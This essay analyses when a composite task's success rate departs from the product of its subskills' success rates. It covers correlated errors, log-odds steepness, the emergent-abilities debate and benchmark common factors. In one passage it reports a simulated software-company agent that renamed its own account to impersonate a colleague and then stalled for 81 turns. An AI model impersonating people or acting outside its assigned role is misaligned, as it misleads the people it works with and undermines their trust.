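# When composite success is not the product of its parts: correlated subskills, retries, checking and alternative routes

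## The product model and how steepness is measured

A composite task succeeds only if each of a set of component steps or abilities succeeds. To deliver a wedding cake, for example, a baker has to bake the layers, ice them, and drive the cake to the venue intact. Each of these is a subskill, a component ability with its own success probability p. The product model is the simplest account of how subskills combine. It multiplies their separate success probabilities, p1 × p2 × ... × pn, to get the chance of completing the whole task. Under this model, a baker who gets the layers right 90% of the time, the icing 80% and the drive 95% would deliver a good cake about 68% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95). Engineers use the same formula for a machine that stops when any of its parts stops.

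In research on language models, the parts can be very small. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, chained simple tasks into 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING" (form the gerund, then capitalize) or translating "hola" into English and spelling the answer backwards. In the nine models they followed through training, the composites mostly reached a given accuracy after their components did. The product model predicts that order, since a product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor. Many other rules predict it too, so the result is a weak test of whether the probabilities multiply.

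### The three assumptions

The chance that all n steps succeed equals the chance that the first succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. This is a theorem of probability, so it holds for any task. The product model replaces each of those conditional chances with the subskill's success rate on its own, and it treats success at every step as the only way to finish. The model therefore makes three separate assumptions.

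*Unchanged subskill rates.* Each subskill must succeed as often within the task as it does alone. A baker who ices 80% of cakes well on a free afternoon may manage only 60% at two in the morning with more layers in the oven, in which case the product should use 60%.

*Independence.* Success at one subskill must carry no information about success at another in the same attempt. A heat wave that softens the icing also makes the drive riskier, so the two failures tend to affect the same cakes. In the extreme case, every cake lost on the road already had bad icing, so the drive causes no additional failures and the baker's success rate is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% instead of 68%.

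The product model also assumes that every subskill is necessary and that any failure is final. But a baker can bake a failed layer again or buy one. A second independent try at the layers raises their chance of success from 0.90 to 0.99, and the overall chance to 75%, provided the baker notices that the first try was bad.

### One formula, two curves

Suppose all n subskills have the same success probability p, so that composite success is p^n. There are two ways to draw this.

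With ten subskills, the composite succeeds about once in a thousand attempts at p = 0.5, 3% of the time at 0.7, 11% at 0.8, 35% at 0.9, and 90% at 0.99. This is the curve people have in mind when they say that success stays near zero and then shoots up. Success rises slowly at low p, but the rate is easy to mistake for zero. At p = 0.6, a tester who runs a hundred attempts will more likely than not see no successes.

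Now hold p fixed and let the task get longer. Here the n factors are usually repeated steps of one kind instead of different abilities. Success falls geometrically from the first step on, with no flat stretch at the start, because the hazard (the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far) is constant. Setting p^H equal to a required success rate s and solving for H gives the length that can be done with probability s:

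H = ln s / ln p

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* for language models that carry out long sequences of steps. At a required success rate of 50%, a model can carry out between six and seven steps if its step accuracy is 0.9, about 69 if it is 0.99 and about 693 if it is 0.999. When p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps.

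Sinha and colleagues use the formula to answer the complaint that AI progress is running into diminishing returns. To complete 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps at 50% success, a model needs step accuracies of 0.50, 0.71, 0.84, 0.92 and 0.96. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last but doubles the length of task the model can complete at that success rate. The researchers acknowledge that this result assumes independent steps, constant step accuracy and no self-correction, and their own experiments found that step accuracy drops as the task goes on.

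### Why the model matters for AI

The product model entered the debate about AI as an explanation of abilities that seem to appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness comes from the scoring. If a model gets each token (a digit, say, or a piece of a word) right with probability p, and p rises smoothly with model size, then the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is about p^L, which appears to rise suddenly. In the GPT-3 family, accuracy on arithmetic fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, and the sudden rise became gradual when wrong tokens were counted individually. Schaeffer and colleagues concede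 in a footnote that the independence assumption "is not true" but defend it as an approximation that fits the results.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, accepted the arithmetic later that year but resisted the word "mirage". In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, he describes a hurdler whose jump height grows smoothly with training while the chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks have a similar threshold for success. A long chain of reasoning can go wrong at any step, and partial credit doesn't help someone who needs the answer. That seems right, and it means that a smooth curve under a more lenient metric does not make the steep one irrelevant. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

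Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) applied the same explanation to image generators in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. They trained the generators on circles and triangles of two colors and two sizes, then asked for combinations missing from the training data. The ability to produce these combinations appeared suddenly, which they attributed to its dependence on the product of the separate abilities to control shape, color and size. Some of this effect is built into their scoring, though, since they multiply the probabilities from three classifiers, one for each property. *MOOSE-Star* (2026), on training language models for scientific discovery, uses p^k as the rough chance that a single unguided output recovers all k innovations it is scored on.

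The model also supports a more consequential claim, the missing-skill argument. If a task needs ten subskills, and a system has nine of them at 0.99 but lacks the tenth, composite success is zero, because any product with a zero in it is zero. Results on the composite task alone would not show that the system already has nine of the ten subskills. If the tenth also reaches 0.99, success jumps to about 90%. Applied to AI in general, the argument implies that a system could have nearly every ability it needs for some very important kind of work, look useless at it, and become good at it as soon as it gains the last one.

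Versions of this argument are old. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes the possibility that progress becomes very easy once someone finds "a single last key insight" with much else already in place. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, published in 2018 by the research group AI Impacts, collects several related arguments. One is that half a word processor is not a useful precursor to a word processor. Another is that a machine needs a minimum level of every relevant ability to replace a person, and because its abilities are uneven, others will be far beyond human level by the time the weakest is good enough. AI Impacts found none of these arguments convincing. A more recent candidate for the missing part is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, which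 Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* described as one of the biggest obstacles to truly general-purpose models. In every version, the chance of success is zero only if there is no other way, even a clumsy one, to do what the missing skill would do.

### Measuring steepness

Whether a curve counts as steep depends on what is on the horizontal axis. A convenient measure of steepness is the 10-90 width, which is how far subskill ability must rise for composite success to go from 10% to 90%. A smaller width means a steeper curve.

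For ten equal subskills, composite success is 10% when p = 0.1^(1/10) = 0.794 and 90% when p = 0.9^(1/10) = 0.990, a width of 0.195. For a single skill, the width is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, so by this measure the ten-part task is about four times as steep.

But p is an awkward measure of ability. A nine-point gain from 50% to 59% removes less than a fifth of the failures, while a nine-point gain from 90% to 99% removes nine tenths of them. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), correct for this. On that scale 50% is 0, 90% is 2.20 and 99% is 4.60, so the step from 90% to 99% (2.40) is about as large as the one from 50% to 91% (2.31).

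A better reason to use log-odds than fairness to high scores is that skills often seem to improve along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again near perfection. The standard formula for such a curve is the logistic, p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t0))), where t is time, t0 is the moment when p passes 50% and k sets the pace. The log-odds of this p are k(t − t0), a straight line, so equal steps of time give equal steps of log-odds. If the skill is logistic in the logarithm of computing power instead, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the log-odds. So the width in p measures how much better the parts have to get, and the width in log-odds measures how long that takes or how much compute it needs, which is mostly what matters to anyone worried about being surprised.

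The ten-part task looks much less steep on the log-odds axis. Its composite success rises from 10% to 90% as the log-odds of each subskill rise from 1.35 to 4.55, a width of 3.20, compared with 4.39 for a single skill. The fourfold difference in width has shrunk to a factor of less than 1.4.

| Equal subskills | p at 10% success | p at 90% success | 10-90 width in p | 10-90 width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
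| 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.80 | 4.39 |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.949 | 0.63 | 3.69 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.990 | 0.195 | 3.20 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.999 | 0.022 | 3.10 |

If every subskill gains one unit of log-odds a year, a task that needs only one of them takes 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% success. A task that needs ten takes 3.2 years, but reaches 10% about three and a half years later. Multiplying the subskills' success rates therefore mostly delays success and makes the rise only somewhat faster.

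Adding more subskills hardly changes the width in log-odds. When n is large, composite success is well above zero only if p is close to 1, where p^n is approximately e^(−n(1 − p)). For composite success to rise from 10% to 90%, the expected number of failures per attempt, n(1 − p), has to fall from 2.30 to 0.105, a factor of about 22 whether n is a hundred or a million. Near p = 1, each unit of log-odds divides the failure rate, 1 − p, by e, so the width settles at ln 22, or about 3.1. The width in p keeps shrinking toward zero as n grows.

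Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate the product model with a per-token success rate of p = exp(−(N/c)^α), where N is the number of model parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. For an answer of L tokens, raising p to the power L multiplies the exponent by L, which has the same effect as increasing c. On a logarithmic axis of model size, the curve for a long answer therefore has the same shape as the curve for a single token but lies further to the right. With α = −0.5, a five-token answer needs 25 times as many parameters as a single token to reach the same success rate, and then rises no faster. Its rise looks more sudden on a plot because the flat stretch of its curve falls within the range of model sizes that people have tested. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) extends the calculation to steps that improve at different rates. The combined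 success rate then falls below what a scaling law of this form predicts, as the slowest-improving step increasingly limits it.

Barak's post plots the probability that k coins all land heads against p, the probability that a single coin does, and against ln p. Language models are trained to reduce the loss -ln p. Against ln p, the 10-90 width for n subskills is 2.20/n, so a ten-part task is ten times as steep as a single skill. The same task is four times as steep when the axis shows the subskill's success rate, and 1.4 times as steep when it shows log-odds.

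All of this assumes that each subskill improves smoothly, but some do not. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, track individual abilities, such as continuing a repeated sequence, through the training of small language models. The probability of the correct next token stays very low, then jumps between consecutive saved checkpoints. The jump coincides with the model learning which earlier tokens to attend to, and copying the learned attention patterns into the earlier checkpoint reproduces most of the jump. Success on a composite task that needs such a skill can therefore rise suddenly even if subskill success rates do not multiply.

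The model size at which a skill suddenly appears depends partly on chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random starting points. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add numbers longer than any in training and a group that mostly could not. The split remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but plotting only one run per size could show an abrupt jump. For skills like these, a smooth curve describes the probability that a given model has the skill at all, and is little help in predicting how one model's performance will change.

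## Subskills that succeed or fail together within a task

The product model is a shortcut for an exact formula, the chain rule:

P(all) = q1 × q2 × ... × qn

where qk is the chance that step k succeeds given that every earlier step did. If attempts that have gone well so far tend to keep going well, qk is higher than pk, the success rate of step k over all attempts, and the product of the pk comes out too low.

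### Only the first failure counts

Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any step fails. An agent gets each step right 90% of the time while all earlier steps have succeeded, but only 50% of the time after its first failure. Its chance of completing the task is 0.9^10, or about 35%, and would be the same if it failed every step after the first failure. The chain rule multiplies each step's success rate given that all earlier steps succeeded, so success rates after a failure don't affect the result.

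Averaged over all runs, this agent's accuracy falls from 90% at the first step to 65% at the tenth. A tester who multiplied the ten averages would predict a success rate of 6%, about a sixth of the true figure. To predict it correctly, the tester needs to measure accuracy at each step among only the runs with no earlier error.

Errors do snowball in language models. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their own past mistakes are in the text they are working from, an effect they call self-conditioning. Showing the model only its most recent turns improved performance, while prompting it to check its own work did not fix the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which builds on this work, larger models are not immune, but the effect disappears in models that reason before answering. For a task that allows no errors, none of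 this matters, because a perfect run has no past mistakes in it. Self-conditioning matters when the agent could still recover, or when partial success is worth something. (A decline in accuracy that also shows up in clean runs does lower the chance of a perfect run, but that is a cost of long tasks and not a correlation between errors.)

Some failed runs look very much like a strict conjunction, in which one failed step is enough to fail the whole task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It would make no sense to count those turns as 81 separate failures.

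Wang and colleagues also had a language model trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run. Agents responded to a problem in 34 of the runs, usually by replanning or retrying, but no response fully removed the error. We can't tell from this how often errors are final, because the sample excluded runs in which agents recovered and succeeded. Even in these failed runs, agents sometimes repaired one mistake before a different one made the run fail.

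The chain rule can accommodate recovery if "success" at a step is redefined. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, consider counting a step as successful exactly when the task can still be completed afterward. A wrong turn that the agent can undo then no longer counts as a failure, and the task is a strict conjunction again. But nobody can observe this label during the run, and estimating whether the task can still be completed is the original problem.

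### How far dependence can move the result

Now fix each subskill's overall success rate and change only which attempts the failures land on. Whatever the pattern of dependence,

1 − [(1 − p1) + ... + (1 − pn)] ≤ P(all) ≤ the smallest of the pi

For given subskill success rates, overall success is lowest when no attempt contains two failures, so that each failure spoils a different attempt. If the subskill failure rates add up to more than 100%, this lower limit is zero. Success is highest when every failure falls on an attempt that the weakest subskill has already spoiled. For the wedding-cake baker, the limits are 65% and 80%, and the product of the subskill success rates is 68%, close to the lower limit.

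With two steps, the correlation ρ between their successes settles where in the range the answer falls:

P(both) = p1p2 + ρ √(p1(1 − p1)) √(p2(1 − p2))

Lin and colleagues illustrate the extremes with a single coin flip that determines whether each of two steps succeeds. Each step succeeds half the time, so the product of their success rates is 25%. But the pair succeeds 50% of the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

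With three or more steps, the product of the success rates can be higher than the composite success rate even when every pair of steps is positively correlated. For example, suppose 40% of attempts fail at all three steps and the other 60% succeed at exactly two, with each pair equally common. Each step then succeeds 40% of the time. Each pair succeeds together 20% of the time, more than the 16% expected under independence, so every pair is positively correlated. But no attempt succeeds at all three steps, while the product is 6.4%.

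The condition that does guarantee it comes from reliability engineering. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, a report from Boeing's research laboratories, define a set of variables as associated if any two nondecreasing functions of them have a covariance of at least zero. Let X1, ..., Xn equal 1 for success and 0 for failure. X1 is a nondecreasing function of these variables, and so is the product X2 × ... × Xn, which equals 1 only if all the other steps succeed. If the variables are associated, the covariance of the two functions is at least zero, which means that

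P(all) ≥ P(step 1 succeeds) × P(all the others succeed)

Repeating the argument on the remaining steps gives P(all) ≥ p1 × p2 × ... × pn.

There is a simple way to establish association. Esary and colleagues show that independent variables are associated, and that nondecreasing functions of associated variables are too. Their paper from the following year, *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967), develops these properties further. Suppose each step's success depends on some shared conditions and some luck of its own, all independent of each other. If better conditions never hurt any step, the successes are associated, and the product of the steps' success probabilities is a lower bound on the probability that they all succeed.

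For an AI agent, the shared conditions might be clear instructions or a familiar programming language, which plausibly help with every part of a task. Other conditions help with one part and hinder another. A cold kitchen keeps icing firm but makes butter hard to cream. An agent with a fixed number of steps may do one part thoroughly and run out before it finishes another. Successes can then be negatively correlated, and the probability of completing the whole task can fall below the product of the probabilities for its parts.

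Esary and colleagues note that their bound on a system's reliability is conservative, which is usually what engineers want because it is safer to underestimate how well a machine will work than to overestimate it. This may not be true of estimates of what an AI system can do.

### Why correlation matters most when success is rare

Lin and colleagues derive a formula for how much a clean record raises the chance of success at the next step:

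qk − pk = ρk √(pk(1 − pk)) √((1 − R)/R)

R is the chance that all the earlier steps succeeded, and ρk is the correlation between success at step k and a clean record up to that point. When R is small, the last factor is large, so the few attempts that get that far differ more from the average attempt. For example, if a step has a 90% success rate and a correlation of only 0.05, attempts that are still clean when they reach it succeed 92% of the time if they make up 35% of all attempts, and 96.5% of the time if they make up only 5%.

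A stronger correlation can raise the composite success rate far above the product of the subskill rates. Suppose a task needs ten subskills, each with a 50% success rate. If they are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is 1/1024. Suppose instead that performances on the ten subskills are jointly normal, with a correlation of 1/2 between any two, and that a subskill succeeds when its performance is above zero. The probability that all ten succeed is then exactly 1/11.

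A symmetry argument gives the chance that all ten subskills succeed. Suppose G0 to G10 are eleven independent draws from the standard normal distribution, where G0 is the difficulty of this attempt and G1 to G10 are the agent's form at each subskill. Performance at subskill i is (Gi − G0)/√2, which also has a standard normal distribution. Any two performances have a correlation of 1/2 because they share G0. Subskill i succeeds if Gi is greater than G0, which happens half the time. All ten succeed exactly when G0 is the smallest of the eleven draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1/11.

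The same argument gives 1/(n + 1) for any number of subskills n. With a hundred subskills, the chance of success is about 1%, while independence would give less than one in 10^30. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020) treat other correlations in *Orthant Probabilities and the Attainment of Maxima on a Vertex*. If each subskill succeeds half the time and performances have a correlation of ρ, the chance that all n succeed falls roughly as n^(1 − 1/ρ), apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of subskills then roughly halves the chance of success at ρ = 1/2 and divides it by about eight at ρ = 1/4. Under independence, doubling the number squares the chance, so one in a thousand becomes one in a million.

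Ten subskills that each have a 50% success rate are at the bottom of the curve, though. The table shows what happens on the same task when the subskills improve and the correlation between performances stays at 1/2. The last column gives the effective number of steps, ln P(all) / ln p, which is the number of independent subskills with the same p that would give the same chance of success.

| Success rate of each of ten subskills | All succeed, independent | All succeed, correlation 1/2 | Limits under any dependence | Effective number of steps at correlation 1/2 |
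|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 9% | 0 to 50% | 3.5 |
| 0.70 | 3% | 25% | 0 to 70% | 3.9 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 38% | 0 to 80% | 4.3 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 60% | 0 to 90% | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 93% | 90 to 99% | 6.9 |

At p = 0.5, correlation multiplies the success rate by more than ninety, but at p = 0.99 it adds only three percentage points. One reason is that the success rate at p = 0.99 must lie between 90% and 99%, however the subskills depend on each other. The other is that failures are so rare in this model that two seldom occur in the same attempt, so correlation produces little overlap. This second reason depends on the model's use of the normal distribution. If the only cause of failure were a crash that took out all ten subskills at once, the success rate at p = 0.99 would be 99%. The difference between a 10% and a 1% failure rate matters a great deal to someone who needs high reliability.

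Correlation makes the curve less steep because it lifts the bottom and mostly leaves the top alone. Success on the ten-part task now reaches 10% when each subskill is at 0.52 and 90% when each is at 0.98, a 10-90 width of 0.47 instead of 0.195. In log-odds the width is about 4.0, compared with 3.2 for ten independent subskills and 4.4 for a single skill. So a correlation of 1/2 removes most of what little extra steepness the task had on that scale. This assumes that the correlation stays the same as the subskills improve. (Whether the subskills improve at the same time is a separate question.)

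The table also shows that the effective number of steps in a task varies with p. At p = 0.5, an agent succeeds as often as it would on a task with 3.5 independent steps. Using 3.5 steps to predict success at p = 0.99 gives 97%, but the correct figure is 93%.

### Averaging over easy and hard tasks

Correlation can appear even if the steps within every task are independent. Suppose an agent gets every step right on the easy half of a test's tasks, and gets each step right 80% of the time on the hard half. Its average step accuracy is 0.9, so the product model predicts that it will complete 35% of ten-step tasks. It actually completes all the easy ones and 11% of the hard ones, or 55% overall.

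The product model is correct for each kind of task separately. The error comes from averaging accuracy across tasks before multiplying. For any mix of tasks, the average of p^n is at least the nth power of the average p, because the curve p^n bends upward. The gap grows with n. At fifty steps the agent still completes half of all tasks, while raising the average accuracy of 0.9 to the fiftieth power gives 0.5%.

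The 1/11 example is also a mixture. Once the shared difficulty G0 is fixed, the ten subskills succeed independently, each with some probability u. At a correlation of 1/2, u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the average of u^10 over that range is 1/11. Nearly all the successes come from attempts where u was high.

Whether to use the mixture depends on the question. If a company wants to know what share of its mixed workload the agent will finish, the answer is 55%. If it needs one hard task done, the answer is 11%, regardless of how well the agent does on easy tasks, and retrying does not make the task easier.

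As the agent improves, its success on each kind of task can rise as steeply as the product model predicts, but at different times for different kinds. Average success over all tasks then climbs more slowly than success on any one kind. A varied benchmark can therefore show a gradual curve even if success on particular tasks changes abruptly.

Pooling easy and hard tasks also changes what an error-free run implies about the next step. Of the attempts that get through ten steps without an error, 90% are on easy tasks, so the chance of failing at the eleventh step is 2%, compared with 10% at the first. The chance falls because most attempts at hard tasks have already failed, not because the agent has improved. This makes it harder to interpret data on how long agents can work.

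Direct measurements of the correlation between steps are scarce. Lin and colleagues tested chains of questions under four conditions and found a small positive correlation between step errors in one of them. That is little evidence for a large correction to the product model, at least on tasks of that kind. But small correlations add up over many steps. In a typical twenty-step case, once the correlations reach about 0.13, the researchers' upper limit on the product's error is so high that it allows any error at all.

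### A claim that correlation makes things worse

Some researchers have concluded the opposite: that positively correlated errors make success fall faster than the product. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, from ones that take a person less than five minutes to ones that take more than two hours. They offer a mathematical argument for what they call super-linear decay. If each of T steps fails with probability ε, and the failures of any two steps have covariance ρε², then according to them

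P(all) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

so a higher ρ means a lower chance of success.

Two steps are enough to check this. If each step succeeds with probability p = 1 − ε, the chance that both succeed is p² plus the covariance, so a positive covariance raises it. Suppose each step fails half the time and the two always succeed or fail together. The covariance is then 0.25, so ρ in their notation is 1. Both steps succeed together 50% of the time, but the supposed upper limit is exp(−1.25), or 29%.

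Khanal and colleagues correctly show that correlated failures increase the variance of the number of failed steps, but their derivation then wrongly treats this as making a run with no failures less likely. If the average number of failures stays the same, concentrating them in some runs generally leaves fewer for the others. For example, if a run has ten steps that each fail 10% of the time, the average is one failure per run. If the failures are independent, 35% of runs have no failures. If they always occur together, 90% of runs have no failures and the other 10% have ten.

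Their data also don't show a general decline faster than the product predicts. They compare two models with the product's prediction, assuming that medium tasks have twice as many steps as short ones and long tasks have four times as many. Mistral Nemo completes 53.5% of short tasks, so it should complete 29% of medium ones, but it completes 12%. Qwen3 30B should complete 33% of long tasks but completes 22%. Under the same assumptions, six of the ten models do worse than predicted on medium tasks, but only two do worse on long tasks, and Mistral Nemo isn't one of them. The models' average success is 51% on long tasks and 52% on the longest ones, where the product would predict a further fall.

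When a model falls short of the prediction, it is probably because the longer tasks also have harder steps. Khanal and colleagues report that the model GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its runs on short tasks before finishing the first subtask, compared with 25% on the longest tasks. The longest tasks therefore seem to be harder from the start, although Khanal and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of correlated errors.

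The sign of the correlation affects what developers should do. Khanal and colleagues recommend reducing the correlation between errors before reducing the error rate. But if the error rate at each step stayed the same, spreading errors across more runs would usually leave fewer perfect runs. Preventing one error from leading to more is useful only if the agent can still recover or a partly completed task has some value. Lin and colleagues correctly conclude from the mathematics that when a predicted success rate is much too high, positive dependence between steps can't be the whole explanation.

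### How many steps matter

A different argument for a small effective number of steps starts from the observation that many steps are trivial. Critics of language models, among them the computer scientist Yann LeCun, have argued that errors must accumulate: a model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time will produce a correct 100-token answer only 37% of the time, and longer answers will almost never be right. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that only a few "key" tokens carry the real risk. They propose

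P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where k of the n tokens are key, with an error rate of e_key, and the others have a much lower error rate, e_non. They suggest that k grows more slowly than n and that e_non approaches zero as context accumulates. Success would then fall much more gently with length, or even level off.

Arbuzov and colleagues rely on a narrower measurement by Fang and colleagues, who compared how well a model predicts each token when given a long or a short stretch of preceding text. The longer text made a marked difference for about 9% of tokens. How well a model predicts those tokens correlates very closely with its performance on other tasks, while how well it predicts the remaining 91% has almost no correlation with that performance.

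If the 9% share holds at every length, k is 0.09n, and success still falls geometrically as the text gets longer. For success to fall more slowly than that, k has to grow less than proportionally to n, which Arbuzov and colleagues say is a hypothesis. As support for k leveling off, they cite a method that compresses a model's context by 99% with little loss of accuracy. But 1% of a longer text is still more tokens, so a fixed percentage doesn't show that k levels off. Compression also concerns how much a model has to keep in memory, which is different from how many decisions it has to get right.

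The tokens that depend on distant context are not necessarily the ones that matter. A minus sign may follow entirely from the line above it, yet getting it wrong can still ruin a calculation. Small error rates on the remaining tokens can also add up. In a 10,000-token answer with 9,100 non-key tokens, an error rate of one in ten thousand leaves only a 40% chance that all the non-key tokens are right. To keep that chance from shrinking as the answer length n grows, the non-key error rate e_non has to fall at least as fast as 1/n. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on a single benchmark.

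A more basic problem with counting only the key tokens is that concentrating the same number of errors on fewer steps does not raise the chance of success. Suppose all the errors in LeCun's 100-token answer occur at nine tokens. An average error rate of 1% means one expected error per answer, so each key token must be wrong about 11% of the time. The chance that all nine are right is 0.89^9, or about 35%, slightly less than the uniform model's 37%. Success improves if some of the errors are harmless, if several fall in the same answer, or if the model can correct them.

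Harmless errors are surely common. A clumsy synonym, for example, is an error by some measures but doesn't spoil the result. So LeCun's calculation overstates the risk if its 1% error rate includes such errors, and the right response is to measure the rate of errors that do spoil the result.

Counting fewer steps, even correctly, would do little to change the steepness of the curve, because its width in log-odds hardly depends on the number of independent steps. Treating a hundred-step task as a ten-step one mainly makes the rise come earlier. Steps that fail together therefore give more support to an argument that AI progress will look gradual than steps that don't matter do.

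## Skills that improve together and skills that arrive in turn

Correlation within an attempt describes how one agent's failures coincide. Skill levels can also be correlated across agents. Experienced bakers tend to ice cakes and pack the van better than beginners, so the two skills rise together across bakers. But when a particular baker botches the icing, a bad drive may be no more likely than usual.

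A tester measures correlation within attempts by running one model many times and checking whether its failures coincide, and correlation across models by comparing many models' average success rates. The two are easy to confuse because pooling runs from strong and weak models, like pooling easy and hard tasks, makes failures look correlated even if no single model's are.

### The same ten skills on different schedules

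Suppose a task needs ten skills, which succeed or fail independently within each attempt. Each skill's success rate follows a logistic curve, gaining one unit of log-odds a year. If all ten reach 50% at time 0, composite success reaches 10% after 1.35 years and 90% after 4.55, the same width of 3.20 as before.

Now suppose that the skills arrive decades apart and that the last one passes 50% at time 0. By then the other nine are practically perfect, so composite success equals the success rate of the last skill. It rises from 10% at −2.20 years to 90% at 2.20 years, a width of 4.39 years.

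Skills that improve together make the curve slightly steeper, whereas positive correlation within attempts makes it less steep. While all ten skills are imperfect, progress in each raises composite success, but once nine are perfect, only the tenth can still improve.

| Gap between one skill's midpoint and the next | Composite at 10% (years) | Composite at 90% (years) | 10-90 width |
|---|---|---|---|
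| None | 1.35 | 4.55 | 3.20 |
| 1 year | −0.87 | 2.68 | 3.55 |
| 3 years | −1.86 | 2.25 | 4.12 |
| Decades | −2.20 | 2.20 | 4.39 |

No other schedule would take the width far outside this range. A logistic skill that gains k units of log-odds a year has a proportional growth rate of k(1 − p). The proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so if P is composite success,

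(1/P) dP/dt = k[(1 − p1) + ... + (1 − pn)]

The failure rates in the brackets add up to at least 1 − P, the failure rate of the whole task. They add up to at most −ln P, because 1 − p is never larger than −ln p. With k = 1, the lower limit gives the curve of a single skill, which has a width of 4.39 years. The upper limit gives a width of ln(ln 0.1 / ln 0.9), or 3.08 years. The task's success rate therefore takes between 3.1 and 4.4 years to rise from 10% to 90%, however many skills the task needs and whenever they arrive.

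If the skills improve at different speeds, the composite takes at least 70% as long to rise from 10% to 90% as the fastest skill does. The composite can therefore rise abruptly only if at least one skill does, and if the skills arrive far apart, that skill must be the last. If the last of ten skills gains ten units of log-odds a year, the composite rises from 10% to 90% in about five months. If it gains half a unit a year, the rise takes almost nine years, however suddenly the other nine skills arrived. Some skills do arrive abruptly, at least in the small language models that Baherwani and colleagues studied.

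The schedule has a much larger effect on how good the other skills are. If all ten rise together, each has a success rate of only 79% when the composite reaches 10%. If they arrive decades apart, nine have been close to perfect for years by then, and may have kept improving in ways that don't affect success on this task, such as speed or success on harder versions.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

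Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Factor analysis and principal component analysis summarize such patterns by looking for one underlying score that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that the first component accounts for 79% on a July 2026 leaderboard, using 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*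 reports a share of about half on a more varied collection. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives the usual share in tests of human intelligence as 40 to 60%.

Part of the factor comes from the passage of time. Any two abilities that improve over the years will be correlated across models from different years, even if they have nothing else in common. When Zhu removed the trend with release date, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the size of the drop is very uncertain, and its 95% interval includes zero. Krakauer found that on four older benchmarks the first component's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, though the later group contains only four models.

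The reason the skills have risen together doesn't affect the shape of a composite curve over time, but it matters for predicting whether they will keep rising together.

A high correlation also leaves open whether the skills arrive together or years apart. It shows that models which are better at one thing are better at another, and this can be true even if every model is good at the first and poor at the second. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, shows how a common factor and staggered skills fit together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it:

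score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, which is the same across all benchmarks. D is the benchmark's difficulty, which sets the midpoint of its curve, and a is the slope of that curve. Fitted to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the formula explained on average 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

Three mathematics benchmarks illustrate the gaps between midpoints. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 92% on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) but 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 87% on the mock AIME at its medium setting but 25% on the research-level problems of FrontierMath. The success rate on a task that needed all three kinds of mathematics would have followed the FrontierMath curve almost exactly.

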